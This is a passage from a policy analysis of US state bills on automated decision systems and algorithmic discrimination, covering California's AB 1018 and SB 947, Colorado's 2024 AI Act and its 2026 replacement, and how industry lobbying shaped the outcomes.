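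Suppose a landlord's software scores apartment applicants, and a manager makes the final choice. A law on software that "facilitates" decisions would apply even if the manager gave the score little weight. Under Colorado's 2024 law, the software had to be a "substantial factor", meaning its output helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. The phrase came from an earlier Connecticut bill. AB 331 used "controlling factor" without defining it, so the landlord could argue that the manager was in control.

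Industry representatives argued that the word "facilitate" could cover calculators, spreadsheets and scheduling tools. Civil rights groups answered that a company could escape a "controlling factor" law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. Neither side supported "substantial factor", which companies found unclear and civil rights groups found too weak.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring software, gives the civil rights groups some support. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. Researchers cited by Rice and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, so the figures do not show how many avoided the law by keeping a person nominally in charge.

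Listing exceptions did not satisfy businesses either. SB 947, one of the workplace bills, excluded spam filters, calculators and databases, among other tools. Employers still complained that it covered "even low-risk applications", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026).

### AB 1018 in 2025

Bauer-Kahan's third bill, AB 1018, would have required businesses and government agencies to tell people when an automated system helped make an important decision about them, let them appeal, and correct errors within 30 days. Developers would have had to test their systems for bias, and outside auditors would have checked their compliance from 2030. Failing to carry out an impact assessment could have cost a developer up to $25,000 per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

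The California Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, and two Senate committees approved it by 11 to 2 and 5 to 2, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Opposition had grown to more than 70 organizations. Hospitals, the health care provider Kaiser Permanente and the medical software company Epic said the bill would raise costs and harm patient care. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that it would impose costs beyond California. In CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a coalition called the bill a "cost driver" that would affect businesses of every size and industry.

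Because the bill also covered public bodies, it had opponents inside government. The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, estimated that the bill would cost up to $300 million a year and warned that courts might have to give up the software they use to assess defendants before trial. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the council said it shared the bill's goal but wanted legislators to exempt the courts.

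Legislative staff also estimated that the cost to courts, state agencies and local agencies could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet in May the state's technology department had reported that no state agency used a high-risk automated system, which CalMatters noted conflicted with past evidence. Bauer-Kahan said the cost estimates surprised her because the agencies had reported so little use. The state probably still did not know what its agencies used, as in the earlier disputes over government software, though the estimates and the report could both be right if nearly all the cost fell on courts and local agencies.

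Before the final vote, Bauer-Kahan conceded amendments that exempted generative AI models, delayed the audits until 2030 and clarified that the bill concerned systems that evaluate people. Earlier changes had excluded some low-risk tools and protected trade secrets, according to StateScoop's *California's high-risk AI bill fails to advance* (2025). The Business Software Alliance, which led a campaign against the bill, still called its audit rules "untested". The alliance said it could support duties that better matched each company's role and excluded everyday uses.

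On September 12, in the last hours of the session, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. She wanted more time to talk to its opponents and to Governor Gavin Newsom's office, and called the delay "not a retreat". Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the technology industry's concerns had helped stop the bill. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group that sponsored it, said more lobbyists had tried to defeat it that week than any other AI bill. She also believed it could have passed, and that supporters paused it to work with the governor.

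Gordon had reason to present the bill as popular, but the lopsided votes make the claim plausible. If it is true, Newsom's expected reaction may have mattered more than any shortage of votes in the Senate. A sponsor who expects a veto can gain more by negotiating for another year than by forcing a vote.

### How AB 1018 ended in 2026

The bill returned, much reduced, on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended. The Orange County Business Council (OCBC), a local business group that opposed both versions, set out the main changes in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026).

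| Duty | 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | From 2030 | No |
| Certain notices to people | Within 5 days | Within 30 days |
| Explanation after a decision, and a chance to have it corrected or reconsidered | For consequential decisions generally | Generally only after an "adverse outcome" |

An adverse outcome meant a person lost or was refused something, such as a job or a loan, or got much worse terms than similar people. The August 28 text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, still gave such a person the right to learn what part the software had played and to ask which factors had mattered most. It also let a general website notice serve as the warning before a decision. It no longer covered criminal justice decisions, whose inclusion had worried the courts.

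These were large concessions. The 2025 version would have required developers to look for bias, while the 2026 version relied on people to notice a problem and appeal after they had been turned down. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has audited algorithms for discrimination, told CalMatters in 2025 that such notices still mattered because nobody can contest a decision without knowing that software was involved. But individual appeals are a poor way to find discrimination, because a rejected applicant cannot see how the system treated everyone else.

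OCBC called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but remained opposed. It objected that the bill would still add California-specific rules and let public officials sue businesses, even though businesses already had to follow privacy, employment and consumer protection laws. Removing the tests and audits therefore did not address its main objection, which was to any new state law of this kind.

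The Senate amended the bill again on August 28 and made it ready for a final vote on August 30. It never held the vote, and the bill died when the session ended the next day, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Nobody seems to have publicly explained why. Time was short because the Assembly would also have had to approve the Senate's changes, but the Senate had had the bill since June 2025, and legislators chose to revive it late.

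Another California bill on automated decisions may no longer address them. In June 2026, the California Senate's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill No. 420* (2026) would have replaced the text of Senator Steve Padilla's SB 420 with a measure on property tax. The legislature had similarly rewritten AB 13, the 2021 bill on government systems, to deal with something unrelated. Anyone tallying bills by number could later count a bill like this as a success.

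### Two workplace bills

Senator Jerry McNerney, also a Democrat, wrote a narrower bill that covered only employment, SB 7 of 2025, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and required them to give workers and job applicants written notice of the systems they used. Employers would have had to announce a new system 30 days in advance. Days before the bill passed, McNerney removed workers' right to appeal and a ban on predicting their political beliefs or emotional state.

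CalChamber labeled 29 bills as cost drivers that year, and SB 7 was the only one to pass with its "most problematic provisions intact", according to CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025). Newsom vetoed it on October 13. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but said the bill would impose "overly broad restrictions" and failed to address misuse directly, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. He also objected to making employers give notice of even "the most innocuous tools", such as scheduling software (Fisher Phillips, *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*).

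Newsom also argued that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would partly cover the subject, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reports that the agency had proposed loosening its AI rules earlier that year after pressure from Newsom himself, which weakens his argument.

McNerney's next bill, SB 947, dropped the advance notice and focused on firing and discipline. It was stronger in other ways at first. The version of May 2026 let workers and their unions sue for damages, and it barred employers from using predictions of workers' behavior to make decisions about them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists 50 organizations against it, including wine-grape growers, movie theaters, landscapers, grocers and self-storage companies. More than a dozen represented counties, cities, schools or other public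 bodies, and only a handful were technology companies or their trade groups. The opponents were mostly potential deployers, who would have had to change how they managed their own staff. The estimated cost was much lower than for AB 1018. The state's labor department had not yet worked out its costs, but the Senate Appropriations Committee thought they would probably be at least in the millions of dollars a year, based on the department's figures for similar bills. The cost to the courts was unknown.

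By August the bill no longer included a right to sue. The final version leaves enforcement to the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors (Sen. McNerney's office, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). Employers may not rely only on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If they rely primarily on one, they must have a person corroborate the result, then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data behind the decision (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

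The change in content probably helped, because the new bill targeted a specific misuse and no longer required the blanket notices that Newsom had criticized. The politics had also changed, since Newsom was about to leave office and was expected to run for president. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had said their support would depend partly on nine AI bills, including SB 947, and that Newsom signed seven. He vetoed the other two, which concerned health care workers, so union pressure did not decide every case. It is hard to tell how much each change mattered, because nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed SB 947 a year earlier.

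CalChamber still opposed the bill, arguing that its definitions were still too broad, according to WilmerHale. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the labor federation that sponsored it, welcomed the signing but told Johnson that there was "still work to do", especially on health care. SB 947 was a real gain for its supporters, and Alajaji counts it among the year's wins for digital rights, but it is much narrower than AB 1018. It offers little to job applicants rejected by software and nothing to tenants or borrowers.

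### Virginia, Connecticut and the District of Columbia

In 2025 broad bills also failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico. Pluribus News attributes the resistance that year to business groups, governors and Republicans in Washington, all of whom cited the economy. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance said the 2024 election had emboldened opponents and that officials feared "they're going to be hurt economically" if they moved too fast. Conservative opposition to diversity programs had also spread to bills against algorithmic bias.

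Virginia's HB 2094 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It passed both chambers, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. In his veto message, he argued that the bill would discourage investment and new jobs, and that it would be hardest on start-ups and other small firms without large legal departments. Michelle Maldonado, the Democratic delegate who sponsored the bill, blamed "lots of coordinated effort" to block such bills in the states.

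In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney removed the algorithmic discrimination duties from SB 2 in May 2025, the week the senate passed it. The remaining bill dealt mainly with disclosure to consumers, incentives for AI safety, and worker retraining. Maroney, a Democrat, said the venture capital industry's views were influencing the Trump administration and "leaking down" to the states. The bill later died, but the house never had to decide whether to accept its central duties because they had already been removed. Connecticut enacted a narrower law in 2026. By that October, according to WilmerHale, Connecticut, Virginia, and California were the three states with a state-recognized framework for independent AI audits.

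The District of Columbia's Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act was one of the earlier broad proposals and one of the strictest. It would have banned discriminatory automated decisions about "important life opportunities" (much the same as consequential decisions), required yearly audits, and let injured people sue. The district's council considered it in 2023 but never passed it, so a veto did not cause its failure.

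### How Texas got a law

In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, first sponsored HB 1709, which resembled Colorado's law. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and required deployers to complete impact assessments. After business groups and free-market advocates objected, Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which became law in 2025.

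Texas counts as a state that passed an AI law, but HB 149 lacks the main duties of an accountability bill. It places no general duty on companies to test their systems or explain their decisions. It prohibits them from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and the attorney general enforces it. Few companies set out to build a biased system, and bias more often comes from the data or from a measure that happens to put one group at a disadvantage. A company that never checks for such bias therefore faces little risk under a ban on intentional discrimination.

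New York made a similar trade in a law on its own agencies' use of AI in employment. A 2025 amendment removed a requirement for impact assessments and instead required agencies to publish a list of their AI systems, according to MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures*.

### Narrower bills struggled too

If breadth were the whole problem, bills on a single industry should have done much better. In 2025 most did not. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted these bills when a little more than half of the legislatures had finished for the year:

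| Subject | Bills | States | Signed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in insurance | 65 | 26 | 1 |
| AI in setting rents | 51 | 23 | 0 |
| AI in employment | 43 | 14 | 1 |

Four more insurance bills had passed both chambers. If governors signed them all, five of the 65 (8%) would have become law, still well below the roughly 20% rate for state bills in general. Some of the others were still pending, but 54 of the insurance bills had already failed to pass their first chamber. The one employment law was New York's amendment, which weakened an existing duty.

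The rent bills had the same definition problem as the broad ones. Colorado's legislature passed HB 1004, which would have banned the sale or use of algorithms to set rents. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, vetoed it. He agreed that landlords should not use software to inflate rents artificially, but feared the bill would also outlaw legitimate software that helped tenants and landlords.

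## Why did Colorado replace its broad law before it took effect?

Colorado passed the kind of broad law on company decisions that failed in California, Virginia and Connecticut, then repealed it before any company had to comply. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it and spent the next two years trying to change it, with support from businesses that feared high compliance costs. The law's late start date gave them time. A lawsuit and a federal challenge came only after a group convened by Polis had already drafted a replacement.

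### How the 2024 law passed

Senate Bill 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, was the Democratic majority leader of the state senate, and Democrats also controlled the house and the governorship. Colorado passes an unusually large share of its bills and had already enacted narrower laws on insurers' algorithms and facial recognition.

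The legislature passed the bill in four weeks. Rodriguez introduced it on April 10, 2024, and it reached the House on May 3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its committees approved it 3 to 2 and 7 to 4. On May 8, the last day of the session, the House passed it 41 to 22 and the Senate approved the final text 28 to 7. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto it, complaining that legislators had "rushed" the bill without studying its effects. The speed probably helped it pass, since opponents had little time to organize. Opponents of California's AB 1018 had more than a year while that bill was in the state senate.

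Legislators also adopted nine amendments. Rodriguez told the Senate that the bill had started with "a much broader scope of technologies", according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Many technology companies moved from outright opposition to asking for changes, though the trade group TechNet said most of the industry's concerns remained. The bill left enforcement to the attorney general alone, which avoided a fight over private lawsuits.

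Rodriguez had written the bill with Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, who sponsored an identical one there. As Colorado's final votes approached, Connecticut's governor threatened to veto Maroney's bill, which effectively killed it. Polis's administration wanted Rodriguez to settle for a task force. The attorney general's office, however, testified that the bill might not have enough guardrails. Rodriguez went ahead without Connecticut.

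Polis signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations". In a letter to legislators, he criticized its "complex compliance regime" and asked them to refine it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. The delay may have made the bill easier to sign, since it would bind nobody for more than 20 months. MultiState pointed out at the time that the start date left two legislative sessions to make significant changes.

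### Two years of attempts to change it

A week after the signing, a group of trade associations told Polis that legislators had left the "overwhelming majority" of the group's concerns unaddressed, according to AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). In an open letter from the State of Colorado (2024) on June 13, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez promised to revise the law. They wrote that local businesses had warned of "prohibitively high costs" from a broad definition of AI combined with requirements to disclose information in advance.

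In the letter, the three officials proposed focusing the law on developers rather than on smaller companies that only used AI in software they had bought. They would have replaced advance disclosure with investigations after the fact and sent consumers' appeals to the attorney general. They also said they were open to delaying the law. The law's sponsor had agreed to revise it less than a month after it was signed.

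Agreeing on the changes took much longer. An amending bill, SB 25-318, died in the 2025 regular session under pressure from the technology industry, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a report based on a tracker of state AI bills. Polis then called a special session for August 2025, partly to deal with the law. Legislators moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, the only change they could agree on, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The delay gave opponents the whole 2026 regular session, which ended in mid-May, to change the law before it could take effect.

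In October 2025, Polis convened a work group of consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. On March 17, 2026, the group unanimously proposed a draft to repeal and replace the law.

### The lawsuit and the new law

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued Weiser in federal court. It brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The company argued, among other things, that the law compelled speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado and was too vague to follow.

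The US Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, arguing in a press release that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The state, xAI and the Justice Department then asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred enforcement of the law until after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

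Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, nearly seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect. The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

### What changed

The new law drops the phrase "high-risk AI" and regulates "automated decision-making technology", which is close to what other bills call an automated decision system. The table compares the two laws' main duties, using the legislature's summary of the old law and the text of the new one in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

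| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management program | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployers | None |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Yes, including what they need for impact assessments | Yes, covering uses, training data, limits and instructions |
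| Notice before a decision | To each person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons for the decision | Description of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
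| Records | Impact assessments, for three years | Proof of compliance, for three years |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix a violation |

The right to 60 days' warning ends in 2030 and does not protect a company that violates the law knowingly or repeatedly. The old law had no such grace period, but it gave companies a defense if they followed a recognized risk management framework and took steps to find and fix violations.

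It is unclear which law covers more decisions. The old one applied when software was a "substantial factor" in a decision. The new one applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. CAID considers the new test narrower, while the law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), thinks it may be broader. Both readings are plausible because "more than trivial" sounds easier to meet than "substantial", but the output must now affect the outcome, whereas before it only had to be capable of altering it. Which law is broader will depend largely on the attorney general's rules.

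The exemptions also changed. The old law treated many banks as compliant if they were subject to suitable federal or state oversight, but the new one removes that exemption. Insurers still count as compliant if they follow Colorado's separate insurance law. Hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except when they make decisions about jobs.

### A rejected job applicant under each law

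Suppose an employer's software scores 500 job applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top 50. A 58-year-old applicant is not interviewed, partly because the software wrongly recorded that she had no professional license. The software also tends to score older people lower, though nobody at the company has noticed.

Under the 2024 law, the employer would have had to do an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of modifying the system, according to HR Dive. A competent assessment might have found the age bias before she applied. The employer would have told her it was using the software and, after rejecting her, given her the main reasons. She could have corrected the license record and appealed. If the employer had discovered the software was discriminating, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

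Under the 2026 law, her first notice could be a link on the employer's careers page. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must describe the decision and the software's part in it, and tell her how to find out the software's name, its developer and the sources of her data. She can then have the license record corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained for the job and have the authority to change the result, and may not simply default to the software's output. The employer can refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable. If it doesn't refuse, her chances of fixing the license error are about as good as under the old law.

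The age bias is now much less likely to be discovered, because the new law does not require anyone to look for it. If she suspected age discrimination, she could sue under existing law, and the court would divide the fault between the employer and the developer. Neither the original Colorado law nor its replacement would have let her sue merely because the employer had skipped a notice or an assessment.

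### Retreat or workable core?

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, regards the new law as a serious loss. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that legislators removed "many important safety and testing requirements" and exempted many of the organizations most likely to use such software. PYMNTS takes the opposite view in the title of its article, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Rodriguez came to think the 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive" and perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

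Goodwin makes the best case that little was lost. The new law voids contract terms that would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to another company, so neither the developer of biased software nor the customer using it can leave the other with all the liability. Goodwin expects this to push both to test their systems anyway, so they can show they took care.

That seems reasonable for large developers with many customers, but the incentive works only if companies expect people to sue and win, and applicants rarely have the evidence. The law also lets companies insure themselves against such claims, which weakens the incentive further. Heavy enforcement of the other duties is also unlikely at first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

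At the signing, Senate President James Coleman, another sponsor, said he had once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied again as James and got the job. He told the story to explain why technology should not discriminate either. But it is a better argument for the tests that the new law dropped, since he could suspect bias only because he had applied twice.

The new law is still stronger than most of what other states have passed. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that it covers small companies and nonprofits. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, apply only to larger or data-heavy businesses and to software that substantially replaces human judgment. California's rules go further in one way, because businesses must often let people opt out of the software or appeal to a person. Colorado kept most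 of the rights of people who know that a decision went against them but dropped most of the duties meant to prevent discrimination.

### What did most to undo the 2024 law

Both the lawsuit and federal pressure came too late to explain the new law's design. The work group published its draft 23 days before xAI sued, and that draft already replaced risk assessments with notices, correction, human review and record-keeping. The main known later change made the law slightly tougher by cutting the time to fix a violation from 90 days to 60. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws came in December 2025, two months after Polis convened the group and 18 months after he promised to revise the law.

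Federal opposition may still have won votes for the replacement. The new law omits the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine names the lawsuit as one cause of the change, along with "extensive pushback by industry" (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The replacement did not end the federal attacks. A July 2026 federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the repealed law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

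From 2024 onward, the main argument for changing the law was its cost to deployers. That argument had failed to stop the bill from passing, but it later succeeded because Polis took it up. He asked for revisions when he signed the bill, got the sponsor to promise to make them, called the special session and set up the work group. He also publicly supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, according to EPIC.

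Even so, Polis did not get everything he proposed in his June 2024 letter. He had wanted to spare small deployers, end advance disclosure and send appeals to the attorney general. The new law has no general exemption for small deployers, still requires advance notice, and has companies review their own decisions. Consumer groups served on the work group, and these provisions may have been included to win their support. The groups could bargain because the old law would have taken effect on June 30 without agreement on a new one.

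### The danger of a delayed start

Colorado had good reasons to delay its law. Officials had to write rules, companies needed time to prepare, and the delay may have been necessary to get the governor's signature. But it also gave opponents a second, better chance to defeat the law. Businesses could point to the costs they expected, and there was no experience yet to show whether they were exaggerating. Nobody had used the law to correct an error or overturn a rejection, so repeal took away nothing that people were used to having.

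A late start also lets a reluctant governor sign a bill and work on weakening it afterward, which attracts less blame than a veto. Each postponement makes the next one easier to justify, because the law remains untested. If the new law starts on time, Coloradans will have waited more than two and a half years from the signing of the original law for much weaker protection. Colorado is only one case, and plenty of laws with delayed start dates take effect as planned. The risk of weakening a law before it starts is probably greatest when the governor and organized businesses both want changes and the legislature will meet again before the start date, as in Colorado.

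The new law has a shorter delay of seven and a half months, but its opponents are already asking for more time. Weiser must adopt rules by January 1, the day the law takes effect. His department published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after the final rules appear, a grace period, or staged deadlines. Weiser's department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also objected to the tight schedule.

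The most important dispute over the rules is about what "materially influence" means. Under the draft, if a recruiter looked at an applicant's low score and then rejected her, the state would presume that the score influenced the decision. The employer could rebut this, for example by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information about her. Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", since a careful recruiter may simply agree with the software. That will sometimes be true, but only the employer is likely to have records of how the recruiter decided.

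The draft would also make companies name the sources of their data and show people their scores on request. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only categories of data. EPIC called the draft a positive step, but EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would still let deployers "avoid responsibility".

The lawsuit could delay enforcement even if the law starts on time. The April court order, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, protects companies from investigation or penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and xAI had until June 11 to file a new request against the replacement. EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that in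 October the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. If the order still applies on January 1, companies will be legally required to comply, but the attorney general will be unable to punish violations that occur before the court rules.

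## How did lobbying shape the outcomes?

Business groups opposed most of the bills that would have put duties on companies, and most of those bills failed. That does not prove the opposition caused the failures, because most state bills fail anyway and lobbyists concentrate on the ones they fear might pass. Lobbying's effect on the bills' wording is easier to trace. Sponsors repeatedly removed provisions that opponents disliked, but most opponents stayed opposed.

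Lobbyists can influence a bill at several points. They testify at hearings and send letters signed by many organizations, so that legislators see resistance from a range of industries. They ask for amendments and warn about costs, which can stop a bill in a fiscal committee. If the bill gets close to passing, they appeal to the governor, and at election time their clients can spend money for or against its supporters.

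### California's AB 13

Ed Chau, the Democrat who chaired the California Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 13 in December 2020. CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, opposed the bill and said it was identical to one of Chau's that had died in the previous legislative session (CDIA 2021). AB 13 at first covered private businesses as well as government. Chau narrowed it twice, and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) organized a letter against each version.

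| Version | Main duties | Groups signing | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Businesses using an ADS would test it continually for bias, assess each use and report every year | 30 | High costs, trade secrets, overlap with discrimination law |
| March 2021 | Companies bidding to sell high-risk systems to the state would submit impact assessments | 30 | Slower and more expensive state contracts, trade secrets |
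| June 2021 | The state would list its high-risk systems and encourage bidders to submit assessments | 27 | Fewer bids, a confusing definition, better to wait for privacy rules |

In the first letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2021) wrote that compliance "could cripple many companies". Its better argument was that many businesses deliberately avoid recording customers' race or other protected traits, and would have had to start doing so to test for bias.

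Once the bill covered only state purchasing, most of the cost to business disappeared. In the April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2021) argued instead that the bill would "drive the cost of government contracts up" and shut out small bidders. Vinhcent Le of the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that helped write the bill, told The Markup that supporters had expected a government-only bill to be easier to pass. Le said the industry then switched its argument to "This is going to cost California taxpayers millions more." None of the three letters gave an estimate of the cost.

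The cost argument was reasonable while the assessments were compulsory, since vendors would probably have passed some of the expense on to the state. It was much weaker once the assessments became voluntary. The California Chamber of Commerce and 26 other groups still objected in *Floor Alert* (2021) that the assessment would be a "de facto requirement" because a bidder without one would be at a disadvantage. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021) that legislators could solve this problem by making the assessment mandatory again. Their analysis also contradicts the coalition's claim that nothing in the bill would keep an assessment from the public. The bill protected trade secrets and other proprietary information, though the state could have published the rest.

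The coalition also wanted legislators to wait for California's new privacy agency to write rules on automated decisions. But the agency's mandate covered businesses, and by then AB 13 covered the state's own systems. The agency's rules take effect in January 2027, so waiting for them would have taken more than five years.

The coalition hardly shrank as the bill's scope narrowed. Grocers, truckers and mortgage bankers signed the last letter, although probably few of their members planned to sell decision software to the state. They may have feared that a definition written for state contracts would later apply to them. Committee staff gave them some reason for that fear by writing that repeated inventories "may lay the foundation for further regulation".

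AB 13 had won all four of its recorded votes by July 2021, including a 52 to 16 vote on the Assembly floor. It then stalled in committee, and legislators eventually used its number for an unrelated bill.

In 2023 Greenlining sponsored another bill, AB 302, which required only the inventory. It had "no known opposition" and passed its first Senate committee 15 to 0, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), and it became law that year. Its definition was somewhat tighter than AB 13's, but it still covered software that only assisted a decision, and it exempted calculators but not spreadsheets. If the definition had been the main problem with AB 13, someone would probably have objected to this one too. The more important difference was that AB 302 required nothing from vendors. Vendor assessments would have given legislators a way to check the technology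 department's 2025 report that no state agency used a high-risk system.

### Did the definitions cover calculators?

CalChamber was right that the original definition was too broad. It covered any "computational process" that "facilitates human decision making" and affects people, which would include a spreadsheet that a restaurant uses to plan shifts. The March version was also too broad because it treated a system as high-risk if it could produce an inaccurate decision, and any software can produce errors. In June, Chau narrowed this to systems "likely" to do so.

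The argument that the bill would cover calculators was weaker. The bill defined a "simplified output" as one with fewer dimensions than its inputs, and CalChamber pointed out that adding 1 and 2 to get 3 fits that definition. But the output also had to affect people materially, and the bill required assessments only for high-risk uses, so ordinary arithmetic would rarely have triggered any duty. Chau exempted calculators and spreadsheets by name anyway, but the coalition still called the definition too broad.

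Its complaint about the exemption had merit. The June text excluded tools that do not "automate, support, or replace" human decisions and listed spreadsheets as an example. It was unclear whether the bill would cover a spreadsheet that did support decisions, such as one that calculated a disabled person's hours of home care. In July Chau agreed to cover only software that "substantially" assists or replaces discretionary decisions, which excluded some trivial cases but left agencies to argue about what counted as substantial.

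Broad definitions can work if the duties depend on the stakes. Since 2019, Canada's government has applied its rules to any technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgment, and the requirements depend on how much a system could affect people. The AB 13 coalition asked for a narrower definition, but it also opposed the duties that remained after Chau limited them to high-risk systems.

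Opponents of Washington State's SB 5116 used more vivid examples at a hearing on the bill. James McMahan of the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs said it would apply to "most if not all" of the state crime lab's work, including DNA and fingerprint analysis. Vicki Christophersen, a lobbyist for the Internet Association, suggested it would prohibit red light cameras. The bill may well have covered the crime lab, but that is a poor argument for exempting the lab's software, because a faulty match can send someone to prison.

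### The Maryland hearing

Delegate Terri Hill's HB 1323 would have required Maryland agencies to buy only systems that met standards for responsible AI, and specified that discrimination through an algorithm counts as discrimination under the state's civil rights law. The definition in the Maryland General Assembly's *Algorithmic Decision Systems* (2021) was as broad as AB 13's original definition, with no exemptions and no limit to high-risk uses.

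In written testimony, lobbyists for the Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, objected instead that the technology was too new for anyone to reasonably determine whether an algorithm's action was discriminatory (Kasemeyer, Wise and Kauffman 2021). They said that exposing it to civil rights complaints would therefore create "tremendous disincentives" to develop it. Kasemeyer told the committee that the bill was "jumping ahead of where we are". Hill answered that the state was not forbidding anyone to use such systems: "We're just saying identify what your biases are up front."

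The council exaggerated the legal risk. The civil rights part of the bill covered only acts that Maryland already prohibited, such as discrimination in hiring or housing, and courts had long decided such cases without a settled science of algorithms. The council had a stronger case against the purchasing standards, which would have required systems to include "equality, tolerance, respect for others, and justice" among their goals. A vendor could not easily have known whether its product complied.

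The council's position also conflicts with CalChamber's. CalChamber had told California legislators that a new law was unnecessary because people could already bring discrimination claims over algorithms. If nobody can tell whether an algorithm discriminates, those claims offer little protection.

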